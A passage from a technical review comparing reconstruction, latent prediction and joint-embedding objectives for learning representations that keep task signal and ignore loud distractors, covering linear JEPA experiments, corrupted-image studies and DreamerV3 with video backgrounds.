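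All the models are linear and have four latents, enough for the signal or the distractor but not both. Huang trained each on one sequence of 6,000 steps and tested it on 2,000 more, at nine scales from 0 to 8. The VAE reconstructs the current observation. The pixel predictor predicts the next observation from the latent. The JEPA predicts the next latent and uses VICReg's penalties to keep the latents spread out and uncorrelated. VJEPA predicts a probability distribution over the next latent, and BJEPA combines that prediction with a fixed distribution learned during training.

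The table shows the test R² of a linear probe for the signal. For the three JEPA models, the probe estimates the next signal from the predicted latent.

| Scale | VAE | Pixel predictor | JEPA | VJEPA | BJEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.930 | 0.999 | 0.981 |
| 1 | 0.973 | 0.980 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.976 |
| 2 | 0.853 | 0.889 | 0.930 | 0.995 | 0.967 |
| 3 | 0.770 | 0.801 | 0.841 | 0.930 | 0.919 |
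| 4 | 0.730 | 0.756 | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.899 |
| 5 | 0.681 | 0.717 | 0.930 | 0.928 | 0.841 |
| 6 | 0.627 | 0.677 | 0.999 | 0.930 | 0.914 |
| 7 | 0.566 | 0.631 | 0.929 | 0.918 | 0.851 |
| 8 | 0.499 | 0.578 | 0.930 | 0.870 | 0.841 |

The VAE and the pixel predictor steadily lose the signal, and the pixel predictor is only slightly better, as expected from the factor of ρ² = 0.81. At scale 8, a probe for the distractor scores 0.62 on the VAE, 0.45 on the pixel predictor, and 0.18 on the JEPA.

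Huang compares reconstruction to PCA and latent prediction to canonical correlation analysis, which finds the most strongly correlated combinations of two sets of variables. When the two sets are consecutive frames, this amounts to ranking combinations by how much they persist from one frame to the next. Huang concludes that latent prediction ignores the noise regardless of its magnitude, which is right about magnitude but doesn't account for how persistent the noise is.

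Huang also proves that latent prediction is indifferent to nuisance features, but the proof assumes that the nuisance doesn't help to predict the next latent. A distractor with persistence 0.9 helps to predict itself, so the assumption fails as soon as the latent contains any of it. The proof also establishes only that a latent without the nuisance does equally well, and doesn't show that training favors it.

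### Why JEPA scores 0.930 with and without noise

JEPA's score is the same at scales 1, 2, 5 and 8 as at scale 0, where there is no distractor, and its training score is 0.947 each time. This is probably not a copying error, because the distractor scores in the same rows differ slightly, and VJEPA's pair of signal scores also repeats, at scales 3 and 6.

A better explanation is that these runs all miss the same piece of the signal. In the four runs with a distractor, the JEPA's distractor score is 0.20 to 0.23 on the training data. Storing one of four equally loud distractor directions would give about 0.25, so the latent probably holds three directions of the signal and one of the distractor. The missing signal direction would then account for about 5% of the signal's variance in training and 7% in the test. Huang used one random seed, so the signal and the starting weights were presumably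 the same at every scale. At scales 4 and 6, the JEPA encoded all four signal directions and scored 0.999.

If that's right, the missing 7% is a failure of training and isn't caused by the distractor's loudness. JEPA misses it even at scale 0, where the VAE recovers the signal perfectly. The missing direction is more persistent than the distractor, and storing it would lower the loss. Huang reports in a footnote that with other seeds JEPA sometimes dropped below 0.5 at intermediate scales, while VJEPA and BJEPA were more stable. The table is therefore good evidence that loudness doesn't determine what latent prediction keeps, but weak evidence that latent prediction reliably keeps the signal.

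### A distractor 64 times as loud, or 1.7 times

Huang writes that the distractor's variance reaches about 64 times the signal's, and that the signal-to-noise ratio at scale 8 is −2.2 decibels. These can't both be right, because −2.2 decibels means the distractor has only 10^0.22 ≈ 1.7 times the signal's variance.

The factor of 64 is the ratio of the distractor's variance at scale 8 to its variance at scale 1. At scale 1 each coordinate has a variance of 0.3²/(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.47, so at scale 8 each has a variance of about 30. The signal must then have a variance of about 18, which is surprising for a process whose noise has a variance of only 0.01 per step.

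This happens because the noise accumulates. The rotation preserves length, so each step adds another 0.01 to the expected variance of each coordinate without shrinking what is already there. Huang states that the rotation keeps the variance constant, but that would be true only without the fresh noise. Over 6,000 steps, the expected variance grows by 60. The increase averages about 30 over the run, and a single run could easily have a variance of 18. If each step also shrank the signal by 1%, its variance would settle at 0.5, and a distractor at scale 8 would be about 60 times as loud.

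So the experiment is milder than Huang's description suggests. The signal is louder than the distractor up to scale 6, yet the VAE has fallen to 0.73 by scale 4, probably because PCA ranks single directions. The signal's quietest direction can fall below the distractor's loudest long before the distractor's total exceeds the signal's. The mild ratio also helps explain why the VAE still recovers half of the signal at scale 8. The signal's accumulated noise also makes it almost perfectly persistent, which makes it easy for latent prediction to select the signal over a distractor with a persistence of 0.9.

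### What happens without the reconstruction loss

Potapov and colleagues used nearly the same system but added the missing shrinkage to the rotation, so their signal's variance stays constant. Their VAE did far worse than Huang's. Its scores fell to about zero as the noise increased, while JEPA's stayed high. They found this result so extreme that they looked for other explanations.

Unlike JEPA, the VAE doesn't use time, so Potapov and colleagues gave it a predictor for the next latent and trained it to decode the next observation from the result. Its scores rose from zero to between 0.1 and 0.2. This is roughly what we would expect from the worked example, since the training objective still favors encoding a loud distractor because of its high variance.

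Potapov and colleagues also tried combining reconstruction with a prediction loss on the latents. The encoder shrank the latents and the decoder scaled them back up, which reduced the prediction loss without improving any prediction. Penalties against shrinking made reconstruction worse. They concede that this fits the JEPA view that the two objectives conflict.

With the reconstruction loss removed, nothing trained the encoder, so its weights stayed random. These random projections beat both the VAE and the VAE with a predictor. In the worked example too, training by reconstruction is worse than no training when the distractor is loud enough. A latent that simply adds the arm and the television, z = s + d, has an R² of 1/5 for the arm, while the latent that is best for reconstruction contains only the television and has an R² of 0.

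Potapov and colleagues improved on random projections without reconstruction. They froze the random encoder and trained a predictor on its latents, then froze the predictor and trained the encoder. This typically scored somewhat below JEPA and sometimes above it, although the results varied a lot between runs. The results suggest that JEPA's slowly updated copy of the encoder isn't responsible for finding the signal, since this procedure has no such copy.

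### Components 5 to 8 and the gated autoencoder

Potapov and colleagues then computed the principal components. Components 1 to 4 did about as well as the VAE's latents, as the theory requires. As the distractor grew louder, the signal moved from these components to components 5 to 8, which then outperformed JEPA. A model with only four latents therefore loses the signal. PCA separates the signal from the distractor very well, but it doesn't show which four components to use.

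Their gated predictive autoencoder has more than four latents and uses all of them for reconstruction, but a trainable gate selects only four to feed to a predictor. The total loss is the reconstruction error plus the prediction error. Each latent has a weight vector of length 1 to prevent shrinking. This model was stable across noise levels and matched or beat JEPA, except when there was no noise.

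The exception follows from the way they prevent shrinking. With weights of length 1, a latent keeps the variance V of whatever it stores, so its prediction error is V(1 − ρ²) instead of 1 − ρ². In the worked example this is 0.76 for the television and 0.0199 for the arm, so the gate selects the arm by an even wider margin. But the gate also favours anything with low variance. A faint flicker with a variance of 0.01 has an error of only 0.01 even if it is completely random, so the gate would select it over the arm. At scale 0 the spare latents contain almost nothing, so they are very easy to predict. Potapov and colleagues call this a minor issue in their system and partly fix it with another loss term. It would matter more in a camera image, where faint, useless variation is everywhere.

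### Reconstruction or a latent that is too small

Reconstruction determines the order in which features enter the latent, and capacity determines how many fit. The VAE loses the signal only because reconstruction puts the distractor first and the latent is too small to hold the signal as well. With eight latents, a linear autoencoder could store the whole signal and the whole distractor in either system, and a linear probe would find the signal at any scale. In that sense, Potapov and colleagues are right that reconstruction isn't the only cause.

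But enlarging the latent is an easy solution only because this television has four dimensions. If a film has 300 components that each have more variance than the arm, the latent needs 301 numbers before it includes the arm. A fixed noise variance can also exclude the arm. A linear VAE with its noise variance fixed at 2 encodes the television, which has variance 4, but not the arm, which has variance 1, regardless of how many latents are free. Kunin and colleagues find a similar cutoff when training penalises large weights, and no amount of extra data removes it. Lucas and colleagues recommend learning the noise variance during training, which allows the model to encode the weaker components again.

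The television can dominate the distances a planner relies on even when the latent has room for both the arm and the television. Suppose the latent stores the two separately, at their original scales. Between two unrelated moments, the expected squared difference is 2 for the arm and 8 for the television, so the television accounts for 80% of the total. Rescaling the latents to equal variance would reduce the television's share to half, but a film with 300 components would still account for most of the total.

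Identifying the signal therefore requires a criterion other than reconstruction, and in both systems that criterion was predictability. Potapov and colleagues propose it as a working definition of signal, but note that in realistic problems the noise may itself be of interest. It works here because Huang, like Potapov and colleagues, gave the distractor a persistence of 0.9 and made the signal more predictable than that. JEPA and the gated autoencoder, which keeps its reconstruction loss, both depend on this difference in predictability.

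## Corrupted images: rebuilding pixels against matching embeddings

In the linear systems, time separated the signal from the distractor. A collection of photographs has no next frame, so researchers make a substitute by changing an image at random, for example by cropping it, shifting its colours, blurring it or adding noise. This is called augmentation, and each changed copy is called a view. A model can learn by rebuilding the original image from a view, or by giving two views of the same image the same latent. The second method, joint embedding, works much like latent prediction, with another view in place of the next frame.

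The researcher chooses how the views differ but has no control over how a television's picture changes between two frames. In *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found that the better approach for noisy images depends on how strong the noise is and on whether the augmentation changes it.

### Pixel variance and recognition

Linear reconstruction keeps the principal components with the most pixel variance. That would do little harm if these were also the most useful ones. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, checked this on TinyImagenet, a set of small photographs of 200 kinds of object. They kept only the top components, which explain 90% of the pixel variance, and trained a classifier on the filtered images. It reached 45% accuracy. A classifier that saw only the bottom components,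 with 20% of the variance, reached 55%. (The two sets overlap slightly.)

Guessing would give 0.5% accuracy, so "uninformative" is too strong for features that reach 45%. But variance is clearly a poor guide to what helps recognition, and backgrounds make it a worse one. For images without a background, a fairly small latent was enough for both reconstruction and classification. For TinyImagenet, the agreement between the two tasks grew only in proportion to the size of the latent.

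Balestriero and LeCun found that deep autoencoders also learn the useful bottom components exponentially more slowly than the top ones, so the rebuilt images can look good long before the latent is much use to a classifier. The reconstruction error barely reflects this difference. Autoencoders with the same error ranged in accuracy from 50% to almost 90% on a ten-class task, depending on whether they had also learned from the labels.

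### The best linear latents

Van Assel and colleagues derived the exact solutions for linear models with k latents. Let C be the covariance matrix of the images and Σ the covariance that augmentation adds, so that the views have covariance C + Σ. Reconstruction minimises E‖x − W₂W₁τ(x)‖², where τ(x) is a view of x. The solution comes from a singular value decomposition:

C(C + Σ)^(−1/2) = RΦPᵀ

W₁ = TPₖᵀ(C + Σ)^(−1/2)

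Pₖ contains the columns of P that correspond to the k largest singular values, and T is any invertible matrix. The encoder rescales the views so their variance is equal in every direction, then keeps the k directions that help most to rebuild the original.

Joint embedding minimises E‖Wτ₁(x) − Wτ₂(x)‖² and prevents collapse by requiring uncorrelated latents with variance 1. Its solution comes from an eigendecomposition:

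(C + Σ)^(−1/2) C (C + Σ)^(−1/2) = QΩQᵀ

W = UQₖᵀ(C + Σ)^(−1/2)

Here Qₖ contains the eigenvectors with the k largest eigenvalues, and U is any orthogonal matrix. The encoder rescales the views in the same way but keeps the k directions in which two views of the same image agree most.

Both solutions become simple when the features are independent. Suppose a feature has variance v across the images and augmentation adds variance a to it. The feature's correlation between two views is r = v/(v + a), and joint embedding ranks features by r. Storing the feature reduces the reconstruction error by v²/(v + a) = rv, so reconstruction ranks features by rv.

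Without augmentation, r is 1 for every feature, so reconstruction reduces to principal component analysis and joint embedding ranks no feature above another. If augmentation adds the same amount of noise to every feature, both scores still rise with v, so the loudest features rank first. This is why Balestriero and LeCun could prove that training a linear autoencoder to remove such noise doesn't improve its latents for any task. It also means joint embedding doesn't automatically filter out loud noise.

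### Why more images don't help

The analysis assumes that each image consists of k signal features plus some noise features in separate directions. Each image receives its noise once and keeps it throughout training, like a photograph taken in fog. The augmentation is

τ(x) = x + θ + αγ

where θ is the ordinary augmentation and γ is fresh noise with the same distribution as the noise already in the images. The alignment parameter α sets how much of this fresh noise each view receives. At α = 0 there is none, and at α = 1 each view receives as much again as the image already had.

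If α is 0 and the ordinary augmentation doesn't affect the fog, both views contain the same fog, and an encoder can match them by recording it. More photographs don't change this, because they make the estimate of C more accurate but C itself includes the fog.

Supervised learning is different because its target is a label such as "dog", which is unrelated to the fog. In a small collection the dogs may happen to be foggier than the cats, but this chance correlation shrinks towards zero as the collection grows, and so does a linear model's weight on fog. Van Assel and colleagues prove that with unlimited data the supervised model ignores the noise whatever the value of α. Without labels, the target is the original image or another view, which contains the same fog, so the correlation persists even with unlimited data, and reconstruction and joint embedding ignore the noise only if α exceeds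 a threshold.

The thresholds follow from the two rankings. Let sᵢ be the variance of signal feature i, and aᵢ the variance that ordinary augmentation adds to it. The lowest scores among the signal features are

η² = min sᵢ²/(sᵢ + aᵢ) for reconstruction

δ = min sᵢ/(sᵢ + aᵢ) for joint embedding

A noise feature stays out of the latent if it scores below every signal feature. If it has variance g, and ordinary augmentation adds b to it, this requires

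α² > g/η² − b/g − 1 for reconstruction

α² > 1/δ − b/g − 1 for joint embedding

With several noise features, α has to satisfy the condition for all of them.

### Loud noise and quiet noise

The thresholds differ only in their leading terms, g/η² and 1/δ. Reconstruction therefore requires less alignment than joint embedding when every noise feature has a variance below η²/δ, and more when every variance is above it.

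If all signal features have the same variance s, the feature that augmentation disturbs most has the lowest score in both rankings. Then η² = sδ, so the ratio η²/δ equals s. Reconstruction is therefore less demanding than joint embedding when the noise is weaker than the signal, and more demanding when the noise is stronger.

For example, suppose the signal has variance 1, and ordinary augmentation adds 0.25 to the signal's variance and nothing to the noise's. The signal scores 1/1.25 = 0.8 in both rankings, so noise stays out of the latent only if it scores below 0.8.

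| Noise variance | α | Noise score in reconstruction | Noise score in joint embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

With the loud noise, reconstruction needs α² > 4, while joint embedding needs only α² > 0.25. If the noise variance were 400, reconstruction would need α² > 499, but the threshold for joint embedding would still be 0.25. With the quiet noise, reconstruction needs no alignment, while joint embedding still needs α² > 0.25. At α = 0, joint embedding ranks the quiet noise above the signal because the noise is identical in both views, while the signal varies between them.

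Van Assel and colleagues recommend reconstruction when the irrelevant features are weak and the researcher doesn't know which augmentations would help, and joint embedding otherwise. In a poster on the same work, they suggest that this is also why reconstruction suits language better than pixels, since the parts of language that vary most carry meaning.

The predictions held on handwritten digits that were reduced to 50 principal components before 50 noise features were added. With strong noise, reconstruction failed unless α was very large. The experiment mainly checks the algebra, because the latents were computed from the paper's own formulas.

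### Three deep networks on corrupted photographs

Deep networks are a harder test because the theorems don't cover them. Van Assel and colleagues compared a masked autoencoder (MAE), which hides patches of an image and learns to rebuild them, with DINO and BYOL, two joint-embedding methods. They used 100 classes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and applied a fixed corruption to each image at a severity between 1 and 5. The table shows how accurately a linear probe identified the object after training, in per cent, at severities 1 and 5.

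| Corruption | MAE | DINO | BYOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixelation | 64.9 → 46.8 | 68.7 → 60.2 | 66.7 → 58.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 61.6 → 44.8 | 67.6 → 59.0 | 67.2 → 56.4 |
| Zoom blur | 64.1 → 51.3 | 69.4 → 64.9 | 70.1 → 63.8 |
| Average relative drop | 25.1 | 10.5 | 12.4 |

The masked autoencoder lost at least twice as much of its accuracy as either joint-embedding method. The type of network doesn't explain its gap to DINO, since both used the same vision transformer. (BYOL used a convolutional network.)

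But each method also used its own default augmentations, and BYOL's include a random blur that may already be partly aligned with the zoom blur. Pixelation and blur also destroy detail in the object, whereas the theory assumes that noise leaves the signal intact. Because the probe tested only for the object, the lower accuracy doesn't prove that the masked autoencoder encoded the corruption.

### Adding the same noise again

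In a separate experiment, Van Assel and colleagues varied the alignment by corrupting CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and then adding more of the same corruption to each view. This raised VICReg's accuracy on the heaviest fog from 43.5% to 70.9%. It also helped SimCLR, another joint-embedding method, in 67.5% of the 80 combinations of corruption and severity. The added corruption didn't have to be as severe as the original.

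It didn't help SimCLR against spatter, probably because spatter covers parts of the object, so more spatter hides more of the signal. Van Assel and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves out noise that is mixed with the signal in this way. They ran this experiment only with joint-embedding methods, so it doesn't show whether deep reconstruction models need more alignment, as the theory predicts.

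Adding the same kind of noise again requires knowing what kind it is. *Breaking Noise Shortcuts in Self-Supervised Learning via Noise-Aligned View Generation* (Patil and Wang, 2026) removes this requirement for noise that is independent at each pixel, even if it is stronger in bright areas than in dark ones. The method learns to rescale brightness so that the noise is equally strong everywhere. It then estimates the clean image, adds fresh noise separately to each view, and reverses the rescaling. On microscope images of cells, this improved the classification of cell-cycle stages by up to 28.6 percentage points. Without the fresh noise, the method did no better than ordinary training, which suggests that the noise has to differ between views.

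Replacing the film on a television is much harder than replacing pixel noise, because putting a different film behind the robot in each view requires knowing which pixels belong to the film.

### What masking changes

Balestriero and LeCun found that masking, unlike Gaussian noise, can make an autoencoder's latents more useful, although the best patch size varied between datasets. Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling*, explain why. They study a linear autoencoder with one latent, whose weights point along a unit vector u. Ordinary reconstruction rewards the direction u by uᵀCu, its total variance. If the model hides a fraction m of the pixels and has to predict them from the rest, the reward becomes

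m(1 − m) uᵀ(C − diag C)u

The diagonal of C, which holds each pixel's own variance, drops out because a hidden pixel can't help to predict itself. An ordinary autoencoder would tend to encode a single pixel that flickers wildly, but doing so doesn't help masked reconstruction. Medina Moreira and colleagues prove that, for suitable noise, masked reconstruction finds a feature shared by many pixels when principal component analysis misses it.

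With masking, reconstruction favours only the variance that pixels share. Masking doesn't help with a television whose pixels brighten together, because the visible half of the screen predicts the hidden half very well. Gaussian noise is independent at each pixel, so storing it would do little to help the masked autoencoder predict hidden patches. Yet its accuracy on ImageNet fell by 27% with this noise, perhaps because the noise obscured the content of the visible patches.

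### Which features a deep encoder learns first

The thresholds describe the best possible latents, but training may stop well before it reaches them. The 2024 analysis by Littwin and colleagues covers the path that training takes in a deep linear encoder. Each feature has a covariance λ between the input and the target. Dividing λ by the feature's variance in the input gives the regression coefficient ρ, which equals the persistence when input and target are consecutive frames. If w is the weight that an encoder with L layers gives to the feature, then

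MAE: dw/dt = λw^(2−1/L) − (λ/ρ)w³

JEPA: dw/dt = λw^(3−1/L) − (λ/ρ)w³

JEPA's growth term has an extra factor of w because its target passes through the same encoder. A feature with a small weight therefore also has a small target, so its weight grows slowly at first.

Both objectives learn features with a high covariance first. They differ when two features have the same covariance but one is noisier. If ρ is 0.9 for the clean feature and 0.5 for the noisy one, and both weights start at 0.001, the masked autoencoder learns the two at nearly the same time. By Littwin and colleagues' formula, JEPA with two layers takes about 5% longer to learn the noisy feature than the clean one, and with five layers it takes about 60% longer.

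The final weights also depend on depth. With L layers, a feature's weight is ρ^(L/(L+1)) in the masked autoencoder and ρ^L in JEPA. With five layers, the masked autoencoder gives the clean feature a weight of 0.92 and the noisy one 0.56, while JEPA gives them 0.59 and 0.03. Even an infinitely deep masked autoencoder only matches a JEPA with one layer. But a very deep JEPA suppresses almost everything except the feature with the highest ρ, so it may lose useful features.

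Later work by De Melo Costa and colleagues supports the role of ρ, although in their analysis the predictor also affects which features survive.

Littwin and colleagues also assume in their equations that one set of independent features describes both the variance of the input and its covariance with the target. They expect real data to depart considerably from this assumption. *CaMBRAIN* (2026) applies their result to recordings of electrical activity in the brain and states that this is an extrapolation from linear networks, not a theorem about its own encoder.

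## Dreamer with a video playing behind the robot

Dreamer is a family of agents that learn a world model from camera images and then practise inside it. Its third version, DreamerV3, is a common baseline in experiments with distractors. Its world model learns mostly by reconstruction, but the latent includes a memory and the loss penalizes information in the latent, so the linear results apply only loosely.

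### DreamerV3's latent and loss

DreamerV3 splits its latent into a memory hₜ, which carries over what a single image can't show, such as speed, and a code zₜ for what the current image adds. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe these operations at each step:

1. A recurrent network updates the memory from the previous latent and action, hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).
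2. The dynamics predictor outputs a probability distribution p(zₜ | hₜ), which is a forecast of the code made without the image.
3. The encoder combines the memory with the image and outputs its own distribution q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ), from which the model draws zₜ.
4. Other networks use hₜ and zₜ to rebuild the image oₜ, predict the reward rₜ, and predict cₜ, which records whether the episode continues.

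The loss is L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 L_rep, where

L_pred = −ln p(oₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(cₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

L_dyn = max(1, KL[sg(q) ‖ p])

L_rep = max(1, KL[q ‖ sg(p)])

The first term of L_pred is the reconstruction loss, which amounts to a squared error summed over the pixels. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here measures how much information the image adds to what the memory had already predicted. Because sg blocks gradients, L_dyn trains only the forecast to match the encoder, while L_rep trains only the encoder to produce codes that are easier to forecast. The maximum ensures that the first nat of information (1.44 bits) is not penalized. Without it, the model could make its codes very predictable by leaving out most of the image.

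Dreamer then trains its controller on imagined sequences of up to 16 steps. It starts from a real latent and draws each new code from the forecast p, since there are no images to encode. An actor network learns to choose actions that lead to high predicted rewards, and a critic network estimates the rewards beyond the last step. Imagination doesn't need the decoder, so reconstruction affects the controller only by shaping what the latent contains.

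*MuDreamer* (2024), which presents a version without reconstruction, slightly overstates the effect of the pixel loss when it says that the loss makes all information about the observation pass through the latent. The latent code is far too small for that. In the copy of DreamerV3 used for the experiments in *STARWM* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2026), the code zₜ consists of 32 variables with 32 possible values each. It can hold at most 32 × 5 = 160 bits per step, while an uncompressed 64 by 64 colour image takes 98,304 bits.

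### How few pixels the task covers

Zhang and colleagues built a test environment called NoisyShape, in which a coloured shape appears in front of video frames. In a 64 by 64 image, the smallest triangle covers 53 of the 4,096 pixels, or 1.3%, and the largest circle covers 21%. If every pixel has the same average error, the triangle accounts for 1.3% of the reconstruction loss. Reducing the background's error by 1.3% would then lower the loss as much as drawing the triangle perfectly. A lamp of 3 by 3 pixels would account for only 0.2% of the loss.

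The reward does little to correct this, since it adds one number per step to an image of 12,288 colour values. *HarmonyDream* (2023) continually rebalances the loss terms during training, which improved DreamerV3 on robot-arm tasks and in Minecraft. But a larger weight on the reward helps only if the rewards already depend on the small object, and in many tasks they are zero until the agent succeeds.

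The background's size matters less if the background never changes, because the decoder can store it in its weights and the latent needn't contain it. Even then, the model can miss a small object because drawing it reduces the loss so little. *R2-Dreamer* (Morihira, Nahar and colleagues, 2026) tested this by shrinking the important objects in five simulated control tasks, for example by making a pole 20 times thinner and reducing a two-link arm's target to a third of its size. DreamerV3 did substantially worse on these tasks than the paper's own model, which has no decoder, although the two performed about equally well on the standard versions.

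Zhang and colleagues also placed a large and a small shape in front of random video frames. A probe could identify the small shape from DreamerV3's latent only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

### What a price on information changes

In the linear systems, the latent had a fixed number of dimensions, and the highest-variance features filled them. Dreamer's KL terms instead penalize the amount of information in the latent. For independent Gaussian features, the tradeoff between reconstruction error and information has an exact solution, known in information theory as reverse water-filling.

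Suppose a feature has variance V and the model stores it precisely enough to leave a mean squared error of D. This takes at least ½ log₂(V/D) bits. If the loss is half the squared error plus β for each nat, the cost of the feature is

½D + β · ½ ln(V/D)

This is smallest at D = β. The model should therefore store each feature with just enough precision to reduce its error to β, the floor, and leave out any feature whose variance is below the floor. With a floor of 0.5, an arm of variance 1 gets ½ log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits, and a television of variance 16 gets ½ log₂ 32 = 2.5 bits.

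A penalty per bit thus keeps more information about the arm than a single latent, which would have stored only the television. Quadrupling the television's variance adds one bit to its encoding and leaves the arm's bits unchanged. But if the total number of bits is limited, the television can again displace the arm. The two features use 3 bits together. If the television has a second component of variance 16 and the total stays at 3 bits, the floor rises to 2, so each television component gets 1.5 bits and the arm gets none.

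Dreamer's price also depends on persistence, which a plain reconstruction loss ignores. The KL terms charge only for what the memory hasn't predicted. If the memory already contains the previous value of a feature with an error of D, keeping the same accuracy at the next step costs

½ log₂(ρ² + (1 − ρ²)V/D)

where ρ is the persistence. At a floor of 0.5, the television costs 2.5 bits per step if it shows static, but only about 1.4 if its persistence is 0.9. The arm, with variance 1 and persistence 0.99, costs about 0.01. So the price discourages the model from storing static more than it discourages storing a smoothly moving film. The formula is only a rough guide to DreamerV3, whose code isn't Gaussian and whose first nat is free.

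Hafner and colleagues note that earlier world models needed a stronger KL penalty for complex 3D scenes, to simplify the latent, and a weaker one for games in which single pixels matter. They found that the free nat and the small weight of 0.1 work for both. But no setting of the penalty can distinguish a feature the task depends on from an irrelevant one that is equally predictable and contributes equally to the reconstruction loss.

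### What stored noise does to control

Zhang and colleagues tested whether DreamerV3 stores the background. In one version of NoisyShape, the background switched at random among 20 frames. A probe identified the current background frame from the latent 82% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing.

Storing the background can do harm even when the latent has room for both the background and the task, and the shapes show why. The agent's actions change the shape's form, size and colour, while its position is random at every step. Zhang and colleagues trained small neural networks to identify the form from the latent, both right after encoding and after 15 steps of imagination. The table gives their accuracy for DreamerV3, in per cent, where guessing scores 25.

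| Position | Background | After encoding | After 15 imagined steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Plain | 100 | 100 |
| Random | Plain | 99.9 | 67.6 |
| Random | Random video frames | 69.4 | 29.0 |
| Random | Video in order | 78.0 | 27.0 |

In the second row, the latent has enough capacity, since the form can be read from it almost perfectly after encoding. The position is the only noise, yet the model loses the form in a third of cases while imagining. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that the model has to forecast everything the encoder stores, including things that can't be predicted. Each imagined step then draws a new random position, and the resulting latent is the input for the next step. An actor trained on these sequences learns from imagined states in which some of the information about the robot has been lost.

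Noise stored in the latent also makes the controller harder to train. The actor and critic receive the whole latent, so they need enough experience to learn that the same posture requires the same action in front of a forest or a street. With few episodes, the critic may assign high value to forest backgrounds because they happened to coincide with high rewards. More experience corrects this, which fits the earlier result that driving videos only delayed Plan2Explore.

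Planners that measure the distance to a goal image can also choose a worse plan because of small errors in predicting the television. Dreamer doesn't plan this way. The robot can't affect the television, so the television should add the same amount to every plan's distance and leave their order unchanged, but learned predictions are never exact. Suppose plan A would leave the arm at a squared distance of 0.1 from its goal, and plan B at 0.3. The television's latent is 4 away from the goal image under both plans, but the model predicts 4.05 under plan A, an error of about 1%. Squaring the television's predicted distance and adding the arm's squared distance gives 16.5 for A and 16.3 for B, so the planner chooses B.

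### The Distracting Control Suite

The DeepMind Control Suite is a collection of simulated robot tasks, such as making a two-legged walker walk or swinging a pole upright on a cart. Scores go up to 1,000. The camera, lighting and background stay constant, so almost everything that changes in the image matters for the task. *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) adds camera movement, changes in object colour and real background videos to six of these tasks, while keeping the physics the same. The videos play forwards and then backwards so that they loop without cuts.

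The easy level uses four videos and slight changes of camera and colour. The medium level uses eight videos and changes twice as large. Stone and colleagues tested only model-free agents, which learn to act without predicting future observations. One of the best, SAC with randomly cropped images, averaged 836 on the original tasks. With moving distractions, it averaged 270 at the easy level and 89 at the medium level. The best agents at the medium level barely beat agents whose camera pointed away from the robot.

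The videos account for only part of this. Another agent, QT-Opt with random crops, kept 87% of its score when only an easy-level video was playing, 80% when only the camera moved and 97% when only the colours changed. If these effects were independent, it would have kept 68% with all three combined, but it kept 42%. This is probably because a moving camera shifts both the robot and the video, which makes them harder to tell apart.

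Recent work on world models mostly uses simpler versions, so scores from different papers aren't comparable. *TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) kept the camera and colours fixed and drew a new video frame at every step. DreamerV3's mean score over six tasks fell from 777 to 397. Its score hardly changed when the task was to make the walker stand (977 to 966), but fell from 849 to 125 when the task was to swing up the pole. The pole is thin and the walker is large, so the share of the image each takes up may explain some of the difference.

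Zhang and colleagues took their videos from a different benchmark, which also removes the floor so that the video fills the background. They either played each video in order or shuffled its frames. Over six tasks, DreamerV3 averaged 826 with the plain background, 165 with the video in order and 247 with shuffled frames. It did worse with the ordered video even though it trained for 3 million steps instead of 1 million. We would expect this if the model is penalized for the information it stores, because a coherent video takes less information to store. However, shuffling also shows the controller each posture against more varied backgrounds, which may help it learn to ignore them. In two of the six tasks, DreamerV3 scored higher with the ordered video.

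### Dropping the decoder

Removing the reconstruction loss removes the pressure to draw the background, but something else has to make the latent informative. Li (2026), in *Contrastive World Models*, starts from the reconstruction term and subtracts ln p(oₜ), which doesn't depend on the latent and so doesn't change which latent is best:

E[ln p(oₜ | sₜ) − ln p(oₜ)] = E[ln (p(oₜ, sₜ) / (p(oₜ) p(sₜ)))]

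Here sₜ is the whole latent. The right-hand side is the mutual information between latent and image, and it can be estimated without drawing anything. Li's model does this with a matching task:

1. It takes the latent at time t and the actions that the agent carried out over the next few steps.
2. It encodes the image that followed, along with images from other recordings in the batch, as grids of patches.
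3. It scores how well each patch fits the latent and actions, and training raises the score of the true patch relative to the others.

Maximizing mutual information does not alone lead the model to leave out the film, because information about the film counts as much as any other. Unlike reconstruction, the matching task needs only limited information. Picking the right image out of 50 takes at most log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 bits, so once the model can do it, encoding more detail brings no benefit. The images also come from the future, so encoding fresh static doesn't help. But a coherent film could still provide the 5.6 bits, since knowing which film is playing rules out most of the other recordings.

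Li compared this model with the original Dreamer on three tasks, with three runs of each. The two did about equally well with a plain background. With coloured balls bouncing behind the robot, Li's model matched or beat Dreamer on two tasks. With full-colour natural videos, it was far ahead on all three, while Dreamer made little progress. A third model, also without a decoder, learned to predict the embedding that a slowly updated encoder produced for a future image. It failed on every task once the balls were added, so removing the decoder isn't enough. Li suspects that this model encoded the balls' motion, which would fit the linear result that latent prediction stores whatever is most predictable. Li credits the better results to matching individual patches, but didn't test the model without it.

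The choice also depends on the background. Li points out that in the original Dreamer experiments, which used clean simulators, a contrastive version did worse than reconstruction on most tasks.

Morihira and colleagues' R2-Dreamer needs no other images for comparison. A linear layer maps the latent to a vector kₜ, which should match the embedding eₜ that the encoder computed from the image. Over a batch, the model calculates the correlation Cᵢⱼ between each coordinate of kₜ and each coordinate of eₜ, and minimises

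Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + α Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ²

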